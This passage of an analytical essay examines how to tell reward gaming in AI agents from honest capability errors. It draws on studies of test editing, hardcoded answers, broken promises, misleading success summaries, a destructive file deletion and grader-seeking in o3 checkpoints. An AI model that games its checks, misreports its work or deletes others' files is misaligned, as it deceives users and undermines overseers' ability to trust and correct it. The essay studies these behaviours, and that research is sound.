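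The essay's other examples leave the same uncertainty. On hard tasks with complicated constraints, the models often relaxed the constraints until the result was worthless. Greenblatt thinks this happened partly because they misunderstood the task and partly because training had let them get away with not checking their new version. When one agent didn't point out another's cheating, Greenblatt couldn't tell whether it was unwilling or just bad at noticing. An agent's silence about its own cheating seemed more clearly misaligned.

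A prompt admission seems like a useful test for such cases because it is evidence against one capability explanation, that the model couldn't have known the work was incomplete. In the conversion task, the admission makes the claim about compatibility harder to excuse.

But the question also gives the model new help by naming the thing to check. In another of Greenblatt's examples, an agent built a set of multi-step questions in which one of the intermediate answers appeared in the question itself. When asked to show some of the data, it presented a neatly formatted sample without comment. When asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. The agent may habitually keep quiet about problems it notices, or it may habitually fail to look for them until someone asks.

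Admissions can also be false. Greenblatt found that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there must be one, and once the model kept asking where the issue was when there was none. To use the test properly, an evaluator would have to ask the same question of agents that had finished the job and count how many falsely admitted to a problem. A model's explanation of its behavior is even weaker evidence. After inventing a time limit as a reason to stop, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for an excuse, but Greenblatt doubts that the model has enough insight into itself for this to be much better evidence than another AI's reading of the log.

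Even a reliable admission would be evidence only about the agent's report, not about whether the agent that admitted to an incomplete conversion could have completed it. The unfinished code and the misleading summary are separate failures, and the first can be a capability error even if the second is a bluff that training rewarded. To find out whether the agent could have finished the code, someone would have to do what Jain did with the copied fixes and remove the option of succeeding with less than the full task.

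What an agent writes before its report is better evidence of what it knew than a later admission, because no one has yet prompted it to reconsider. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user in its summary that it had converted the integration tests, with a tick beside the claim. Failing to convert that test was a lapse in skill, but the recorded reasoning rules out ignorance as the cause of the misleading summary.

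Such records can't sort every failure, because models differ in what they write down. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used an AI judge to look for signs that agents recognized what they were doing. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of the runs in which they took the shortcut. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47.1% of its 34 cases. An evaluator who required visible awareness would therefore count nearly all of the other agents' cases as reward gaming but only slightly more than half of Kimi K2.5's, even though the behaviour was much the same.

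Sometimes researchers can answer both questions from a log and still can't give the failure a single label. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that tried to look up an artwork's place in an online list. The page returned only an opening sentence and none of the entries. The agent said that the work was number 17, claimed that the article stated this directly, and added a gallery number it had no source for. It didn't have the information it needed, and it also told the user that it had verified everything.

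## Does reward gaming require intent?

Reward gaming does not require intent. Training selects behaviour by its score, so it can reinforce a habit because it fooled graders, even if nothing in the system represents a grader, a score or a deception. The robot hand is the clearest case. Large language models are harder to judge because some of them do represent their graders, and experiments show that this can change their behaviour.

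"Intent" also covers two separate things, knowing that an output is wrong and aiming the output at whatever scores it. The shop assistant claimed features it had been told were missing, so it had the information that its claims were false, but nothing in the experiment indicates that it was reasoning about a reward model. A model can also aim at a grader and produce good work, if it thinks the grader rewards good work.

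### What reward does to a system

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, and these can be entirely about trash, such as recognising it and reaching for it. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason to expect that, because thoughts about the button never led to a press and so training never strengthened them.

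Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward, because training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet it didn't produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

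*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests. A skipped test can't fail, so a grader that looks only for failures will pass the work, and training will strengthen the rule "if a test is difficult, skip it". The rule refers to difficulty, not to graders, so the model can follow it without reasoning about reward. It also applies mainly near the limit of the model's ability, so the habit can count as both reward gaming and a capability error.

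Coding agents now often hardcode test answers, but this does not necessarily contradict Turner's claim. Hardcoding is an unintended way of passing a test, and a model can learn it the same way it learns to skip tests. A system that wanted reward for its own sake would go after the score itself, for example by overwriting the stored number when there was no task to do. The essay's definition blurs this distinction, because a system counts as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward, even if it has no representation of reward. A model that hardcoded answers at every opportunity might therefore qualify.

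Language models weaken the argument in a different way. The AI with the trash can starts out with no thoughts about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning when its own reinforcement learning begins. The thought "this is what the tests will check" can therefore occur early and be strengthened when it leads to a pass. Turner said in 2022 that the essay had not analysed what pretraining would change. The essay also grants that training on a broad mix of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since tasks as different as mazes and sonnets have little in common except reward. Developers now train their most capable models in roughly this way, on a wide range of graded tasks.

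### Reflexes and reward-pursuit

The two possible results got their names in a 2026 debate about misbehaving AI agents. A reward-instilled reflex is a learned heuristic, a fixed habit that the model repeats whether or not it still serves any purpose. In flexible reward-pursuit, the model adapts its behavior to the circumstances so that it keeps achieving whatever it believes is rewarded.

The proposed test is to remove the rationale for a behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops. Suppose someone tells the test-skipping model that skipped tests now count as failures. If it keeps skipping them, the habit looks like a reflex. If it switches to hardcoding the answers, it is pursuing a pass by any available means. Many annoying habits of current models look like reflexes by this standard. A model may use a stock phrase that presumably pleased an AI judge in training, explain accurately why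 the phrase irritates the user, and then use it again. Greenblatt's agent behaved similarly when it again did only part of a conversion after explicit instructions.

Neither result of the test is conclusive, though. A user who says "I dislike this" tells the model about the user, not about the grader that trained it, so a model that was pursuing the grader's approval might carry on too. A model may also keep skipping tests because it lacks the skill to make them pass. And if the model stops skipping tests and starts working honestly, it may be responding to the new scoring rule or doing what its user clearly wants.

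Researchers who think that models pursue reward also object to the reliance on everyday experience. Someone who mostly discusses software design with a model gives it little to game, while people who leave agents alone for hours with a test suite report cheating fairly often. These researchers also point to recent experiments showing that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The other side accepts that finding. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the misbehaviour in ordinary use comes from pursuing reward, and whether a model that pursues reward in a graded exercise also does so in conversation.

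There is also no obvious line between a very good reflex and simple goal pursuit. More varied training would make a habit depend on more features of the situation, and once it responds to enough of them, it starts to look like a strategy.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found a way to directly vary a model's beliefs about its grader. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The definition leaves open whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also counts monitors that watch a model in ordinary use as graders.

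Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants isn't a reliable test of its motives, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. In one trial, a model made the reassuring choice to side with users, but it did so because it reasoned that graders would reward this. The test was meant to detect that motive.

The researchers therefore implanted the belief by further training. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers kept the documents focused on what each party wants and avoided examples of models acting on it, so that neither copy could simply imitate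 an example. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

If the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

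The researchers found that they had to give two parties opposing preferences, because when they implanted only one party's preference, models inferred the others' from it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from its documents that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

This method is a powerful way to separate gaming from inability. Capable coding models can write both a loop and a comprehension, so lack of skill poorly explains a switch from one to the other. The researchers also tested two other neutral choices, single or double quotation marks and two styles of error handling, as well as conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and between the grader and a fictional EU law.

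To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and that version's gaps had moved towards users compared with the original model. But the method still gave the wrong sign where they thought they knew the answer.

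They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against all three opponents, and the estimated probability of growth rounds to 100% in each case. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less. But on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and user more likely shrank than grew.

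The more troubling result, about honesty, comes from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, even though it can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
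|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. In one record from the promise task, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, raised the option of admitting that it couldn't finish, and wrote that the unit tests would then fail, before making the promise and breaking it. Højmark and colleagues chose that record as an illustration, but the percentages don't depend on it.

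The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the other copy, which became honest when it learned that honesty would score well, even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. Sensitivity to a grader can produce good behaviour as well as bad, but the good behaviour might last only as long as the model believed the grader rewarded it.

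Later checkpoints might simply be better at using what they had read. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but the late one mentioned the documents more often while it worked. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the answers in which a model had correctly recalled a preference, and the average gap still grew. But that check used very few of the early checkpoint's answers, at most 1.1% on each of the ten tasks added for the o3 study. The researchers also didn't set the grader against a rival closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, which would have shown whether the late checkpoint was responding to graders or to anything associated with code. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, so it is a weak guide to how fast reward-seeking grows elsewhere.

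Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence that some models adapt to what they believe about their graders. In separate tests for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of records and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, which suggests that reading a model's reasoning would miss some cases. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

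### Hacking and reward-seeking come apart

A grader gap of zero doesn't rule out reward gaming, so the size of the gap can't separate gaming from honest error. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking and reward hacking do not imply each other. The test-skipping model hacks without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker whose grader rewards honest work may never hack.

The two tend to occur together. Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the only grader, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models' choices between comprehensions and loops with those of the original models, averaging over the grader's three opponents.

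| Model | Grader gap in the original | Grader gap after training to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The rise in gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain as a reflex. A rule such as "edit the test file" has nothing to do with how a program builds a list, and the implanted documents never mentioned the exploits the model had learned. The training seems to have taught the model something more general about pleasing graders.

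Kimi K2.5 may be closer to the test-skipping model. After the researchers implanted the new beliefs, the version trained to hack still edited test files in 13% of runs on a task with an impossible test, while the original never did. But its grader gap was only 15 points, and 7 when the grader's opponent was the user. The small gap fits a model that hacks mainly from habit, but it could also mean that Kimi, which a different company built, didn't connect documents about OpenAI's grader with its own situation. Redwood's impression was that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply and reasoned less explicitly about reward.

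From these figures, reward-seeking appears to be a matter of degree. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before it was trained to hack, and o3 went from slightly sensitive at the early checkpoint to very sensitive at the late one. The degree can also vary within one model. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might reason about graders when writing code and rely on simpler habits in conversation. They exclude older systems that had no awareness of their situation, and their examples include the 2017 OpenAI post that described the robot hand. But they add that this boundary isn't sharp, because awareness comes in degrees and models may represent "grader" or "reward" in different ways.

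### When a task is going badly

Some of what drives a model to cheat may have little to do with graders. A good candidate is the "going badly" signal that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found in three open models. They had each model write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or merging two versions of a program. In some stories the work advanced, and in others every fix broke something else. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions banned any mention of feelings. The researchers subtracted the average internal activity for the good stories from the average for the bad ones, and used the difference to measure how badly a task seemed to be going. The measure rose with the number of times a fix had failed according to a message, but not with the number of seconds a test run had taken.

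They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task whose tests contradicted each other, so that it could pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's internal activity. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns. But no particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating had at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. After a cheat, the signal fell almost to its level on a solvable version of the task.

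On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, moderately reducing the signal lowered the rate to 39%. On another task, increasing the signal raised the rate from 41% to 87%. The change came from how long the model kept trying honest fixes rather than from what it knew about the task, since it recognised under both moderate settings that the tests were impossible. In runs where the model still cheated after the reduction, it first edited a test at around turn 62, compared with turn 45 normally. These interventions were about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise, so the signal probably explains only part of the cheating that happens without them.

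This complicates the choice between reflex and pursuit. The researchers built the signal without any reference to graders or rewards, yet it affects whether the model games the test. A model can therefore know that it is breaking a rule while the thing that tips it into doing so is closer to frustration than to a plan for getting reward. (About a third of the signal overlaps with the models' representations of emotions, mostly negative ones, though that doesn't show that the models feel anything.)

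The results were less clear in the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal didn't separate cheating from honest failure. Reducing it cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random changes to the model's activity cut cheating even further, apparently because the model then reasoned for longer and solved more problems honestly. The effect may therefore have little to do with this signal in particular.

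A signal built up in Gemma-4-31B before it cheated on an impossible programming task, but not before it copied a competitor's finished work on a business-writing task. The instructions for the writing task didn't clearly forbid opening that work, and changing the signal had no clear effect on how often the model copied. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the signal drives only cheating that the model recognises as cheating. That would be an important finding about intent, but one ambiguous task is weak evidence for it. Most of the copying also happened after at most one rejection, when little failure had accumulated, which would explain the missing build-up whether or not the model recognised copying as cheating.

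The clearest statement of intent in the study came from GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose signal was least informative. It had failed 23 times on a hard programming problem and had access to an off-limits function that returned the answer. It wrote, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". A single excerpt doesn't show how often models reason this way, and written reasoning doesn't always match what drives a model's behaviour. But if we take the excerpt at face value, the model meant to game the test because it couldn't pass honestly, so establishing intent would not rule out a capability error.

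## Should reward gaming be defined by training history or by behaviour?

We don't need to know how OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to see that its plan to use a banned function is a plan to cheat. But the robot hand's hovering counts as reward gaming because graders approved of it during training and their approval reinforced it. People use the same term for both cases, and *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes splitting the term in two.

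"Misspecified-reward exploitation" is a training-history definition. It applies when a model, during reinforcement learning, earns a high score through a strategy that its developers did not want to reward. It is a property of (M, R, R′), where M is the model at some stage of training, R is the reward it trained on and R′ is the reward the developers wanted. For example, an agent that was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one learned to flip the red brick over instead. To diagnose this kind of gaming, a researcher has to examine R as well as M's behaviour.

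"Task gaming" is defined by behaviour and applies when a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview had the script copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights to simulate fine-tuning. In a milder case, a model had to write a haiku that would be judged on its syllables and number of nature words, and it opened with "tree" five times.

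Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming both involve a proxy that stands in for a purpose. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the proxy is the training reward and the purpose is the developer's. In task gaming, the proxy is a measure the model knows about, such as a set of tests, and the purpose is the user's. The model need not have been trained on that measure.

The two definitions often cover the same case, for instance when training rewards hardcoded test answers and the model keeps hardcoding them for users. But a model that flatters people because its reward model scored flattery highly has exploited a flawed reward without cheating on any task. Conversely, some people speculate that well-designed training made models persistent, and that this persistence led them to cheat on tasks they couldn't finish. The post's author worries that readers will see task gaming and assume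 that a flawed reward caused it. One paper, for example, explains specification gaming with cases from training, then demonstrates it with released models that cheat at chess, without examining their training.

Neither definition mentions ability. The fake speed-up fits the behavioural definition, and o1-preview produced it just after failing to find a real one.

### What the formal definition covers

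Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, written π, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that π earns on average under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

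The two reward functions rank two policies in opposite orders. If one is the proxy and the other is the true reward, a system could improve its score while doing worse at what people wanted.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic forms a hackable pair with the true reward, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy unsafe. A proxy that treats the rooms as equal is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would then choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5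 together, over the kitchen alone.

Hackability is a property of two reward functions, so it can hold before any training takes place. It involves the R and R′ of the training-history definition but not M. It is also symmetric, so a hackable pair stays hackable if the proxy and the true reward are swapped, because the mathematics doesn't identify either one as correct.

Whether a reward can be gamed depends partly on the system's abilities, because they determine which policies it can carry out. If the robot's battery lasts for just one room, the attic-only proxy is safe, since no single room is worth more to the owner than the attic. With a bigger battery, the same proxy becomes hackable. A developer who finds a proxy safe for today's system therefore can't assume it will be safe for a more capable one.

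The total J(π) is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards for doing so. If a system can mix its actions freely and two reward functions use genuinely different weights, some small shift in its behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the resulting theorem that, on a large enough set of policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. On a finite set, there is always an unhackable proxy that does neither, except in a degenerate case that the original theorem overlooked.

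Almost any practical proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so the definition helps in deciding when to worry but is nearly useless for classifying a failure that has already happened. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reproduces a less strict one from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

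If reward gaming is defined by training history, it depends on whether optimisation made the behaviour worse, and that depends on which policy the trained model is compared with. The Boat Race models that stepped on and off one arrow had improved on the untrained models, so that comparison shows no reward gaming, but a comparison with a policy of driving laps shows plenty.

### Working properly by the wrong standard

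Philosophers of biology face a similar choice when they say what a heart is for. Larry Wright proposed in 1973, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory ties function to a history of selection. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart's function is to pump blood even if it is too damaged to do so. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it currently contributes to some ability of the larger system, whatever the part's origins.

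Both accounts of function face a difficulty. William Harvey worked out what the heart does in 1628, long before anyone knew about natural selection, which is awkward if function depends on selective history. A heart that has stopped pumping contributes nothing to circulation, so Cummins has a harder time saying what it is failing to do.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) applies the historical theory to trained systems. Training preserves combinations of network weights that had the right effects and modifies the others. The function of a preserved feature is therefore to bring about the effect that led training to preserve it.

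The hand's hovering works properly by that standard, because training kept the movement for winning approval and it still wins approval. It fails by the designers' standard, because the hand never picks anything up. If the hand drifted slightly, so that viewers could see the gap between it and the object, it would malfunction by the standard of winning approval but be no worse at grasping than before. Calling either movement an error therefore requires stating which standard is being used.

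On Butlin's theory, methods of learning also have functions, which come from the engineers who design them (or, in animals, from evolution). The purpose of this training was to produce a hand that grasps, and it didn't. The designers' complaint therefore seems to be with the training set-up, which is arguably what malfunctioned, if anything did. Such a set-up produces hovering when it runs as built.

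Training reinforced the hovering because it won approval, and it won approval by deceiving viewers. Saying that the hovering is for fooling people is a useful shorthand, but it claims too much. A real grasp would also have won approval, and the reward did not distinguish approval for a real grasp from approval for an apparent one. So even a complete record of training would show only that the deceptive movement was among those that scored well, not that selection favoured deception as such.

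Wright's theory also has a well-known counterexample from Christopher Boorse. A gas hose leaks, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Nobody thinks that poisoning people is the leak's function. Butlin deals with this by following Nicholas Shea, who accepts natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of function, but not every case in which a thing persists because of its effects.

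A bluffing habit can persist partly in the way the leak does. In the two-strategy model from earlier, bluffing removed the practice that would have made honest work earn more reward. On Butlin's theory, the bluff has the function of winning approval, because feedback acted on that effect. Preventing practice helps explain why the bluff persists, but is not its function. A training-history definition that mentions only the flawed reward leaves out this part of the explanation, which is about skill.

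### Gaming without a rewarded hack

The most obvious drawback of a training-history definition is that few people can apply it. Developers seldom publish the rewards they used, so outsiders have to infer them from the finished model. Gui suspected that models had learned during training to search for leaked answers, and Naboulsi suspected the same of inventing citations. Both worked with released models, and neither could show that the behaviour came from training.

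Defining reward gaming by training history creates a problem with copies. Butlin imagines a system trained by imitation to behave exactly like one trained by reinforcement learning, and concludes that the copy is not an agent because its own training never responded to the consequences of its actions. The same reasoning applies to gaming. IBM Research described student models that picked up exploits from the outputs of a model that cheated. No flawed reward acted on the students, so a strict training-history definition would not count them as gaming, even if they cheat exactly as their teacher does. Butlin accepts that history determines what counts as an agent, but an evaluator deciding whether to deploy the student will find that kind of answer less satisfactory.

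The most direct challenge comes from an experiment that *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites as evidence that gaming can arise under perfect labels. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems and their tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by special-casing, which meant writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that one input. The researchers first told it that it would be rewarded only if it passed the tests, and that it should do so even if this required special-casing. It special-cased 28% of the time.

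They then tried to build a training set without any hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept honest ones, using an AI judge to detect special-casing. They also searched the results by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest examples. They deleted the instruction about special-casing from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, so the model saw an ordinary request followed by an honest solution.

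On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased significantly more often than the original. When the researchers repeated the training with the instruction left in place, special-casing fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The reasoning before each program probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to satisfy incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct function first. The final answer was honest, but the training also reinforced the habit of thinking about how to get past the tests. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it.

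Training other models on the same 146 examples had mixed effects. GPT-4o special-cased more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, special-cased less. But every model ended with a higher rate than it did when the instruction stayed in the prompts. So the effect probably doesn't depend entirely on a hidden signature that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own outputs.

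The researchers think this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They tested only one kind of coding problem, plus a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train on the programs alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning caused the effect. But one case is enough for a counterexample, and the trained model gamed its tests even though its training contained no rewarded hack.

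A defender of the training-history definition can reasonably reply that history still explains the result. The labels were perfect for programs but didn't cover reasoning, so the training signal was flawed after all, in a place where people don't usually look.

This reply stretches the definition too far. The experiment used supervised training on chosen examples, with no reward function. One can assign an implicit reward to any training process and then call every unwanted behaviour an exploitation of it, but as the post notes, that definition is too broad to be useful. It would count the outdated library call from the first section as reward gaming, because training rewarded the old version of the function.

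### Counting cheats without knowing their causes

Behavioural definitions avoid all this because they need only the task, the rules and a record of what the system did. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted one for evaluations in 2025. The agency judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, and doesn't try to analyse whether the model understood, or should have understood, that the solution was unwelcome. Either way, an unintended solution makes the measurement invalid and comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

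The main advantage of defining reward gaming by behaviour is that anyone can compare models from different developers. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

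| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These scores are imprecise. Faisal reports that the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its distance from the models just above and below it is weak evidence of a real difference. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, however, is large enough to be meaningful. A company choosing an agent can use it without learning anything about either model's training, and no definition based on training history could have produced it.

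But counting cheats does little to explain why they happened. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that speeds up later work. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Perhaps training had rewarded agents for hitting the target and ignoring everyone else. Or perhaps the agent didn't realise the file was in use, or didn't think to check. The benchmark includes cases in which an agent reaches its goal in a way that undermines that goal, and poor judgement can cause this as easily as a habit of pleasing graders.

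The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter definition that has the same problem. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal and is out of scope or explicitly banned. In hacking tests with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When AISI asked models about their attempts afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often described them as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect misunderstanding. If a model takes an out-of-scope shortcut because it misread the limits of its task, this definition counts its capability error as cheating.

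The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on raw capability. This is plausible, but rates of cheating can support it only indirectly, for instance where equally capable models cheat at different rates. They can't identify which part of the training was responsible.

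A behavioural definition also has to specify which behaviours count as reward gaming, and that choice can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. In EvilGenie, counting heuristic programs raised one agent's rate more than fivefold. Two evaluators who apply different definitions consistently can therefore publish very different rates.

### Can the pattern of errors stand in for a cause?

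If one run can't show whether a failure was gaming, perhaps many runs can. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same question at least 30 times in most of their experiments and looked at how the errors varied. They split the total into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, called error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when a model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures are wholly inconsistent.

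On one interpretation, failures dominated by bias correspond to systematic misalignment, where a model consistently pursues the wrong objective, while failures dominated by variance are more like industrial accidents. If that were right, researchers could tell a wrong objective from mere unreliability by repeating the test, without inspecting the model's training or guessing at its intent.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Score a task as 1 if the system does it properly and 0 if it doesn't, with a held-out test so that a fake scores 0. If the system succeeds with probability p, its average score is p and the target is 1. Then

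bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), and error = 1 − p.

| What the system does | p | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never knows how to do the task | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could do the task but always fakes it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fakes the task one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Slips up one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

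Consistent ignorance comes out as pure bias, which the paper interprets as misalignment. An occasional cheat comes out as 90% variance, as an accident would. For a single task scored this way, the share of error from variance is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), or p, which is how often the system succeeds. The paper scores coding agents in a similar way, recording which unit tests a program passes and taking the squared distance from passing them all. Because this score uses only passes and failures, a fake solution that passed would not have counted as an error.

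The multiple-choice experiments use a different formula, based on the probabilities a model gives to each option, and the simple result above doesn't carry over. With this formula, the result also depends on how the researcher records the answers. DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different wrong birthdays in three attempts, would fail every time on a right-or-wrong score and show no variance, so its ignorance would look like a wrong goal. If we score which date it gave, the same ignorance also produces variance and can look like an accident.

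*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a propensity. It focuses on an experiment from the paper in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues took as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. The critic replies that the smaller networks were plainly just bad at the task and had no wrong objective.

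According to the critique, the share of error due to variance also doesn't show how large the error is. A model with tiny bias and only slightly larger variance would be highly "incoherent" but almost never wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so an ideal player would look erratic.

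In reply, the researchers agreed with some of these points. They accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested that they had measured something closer to the consistency of errors across samples. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems, and planned revisions. The term "error-incoherence" is more precise, though the paper still equates bias with systematic misalignment.

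The best defence of the paper came from another commenter, who argued that a very capable system with a wrong goal would know how to pursue that goal, so we should expect it to fail in the same way each time. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. This seems right, but we can't tell from consistent failure whether a system is misaligned in this way or ignorant, because both predict it. Erratic failures could also come from a learned heuristic that runs only when a task gets hard, and that heuristic could be a direct product of a flawed reward.

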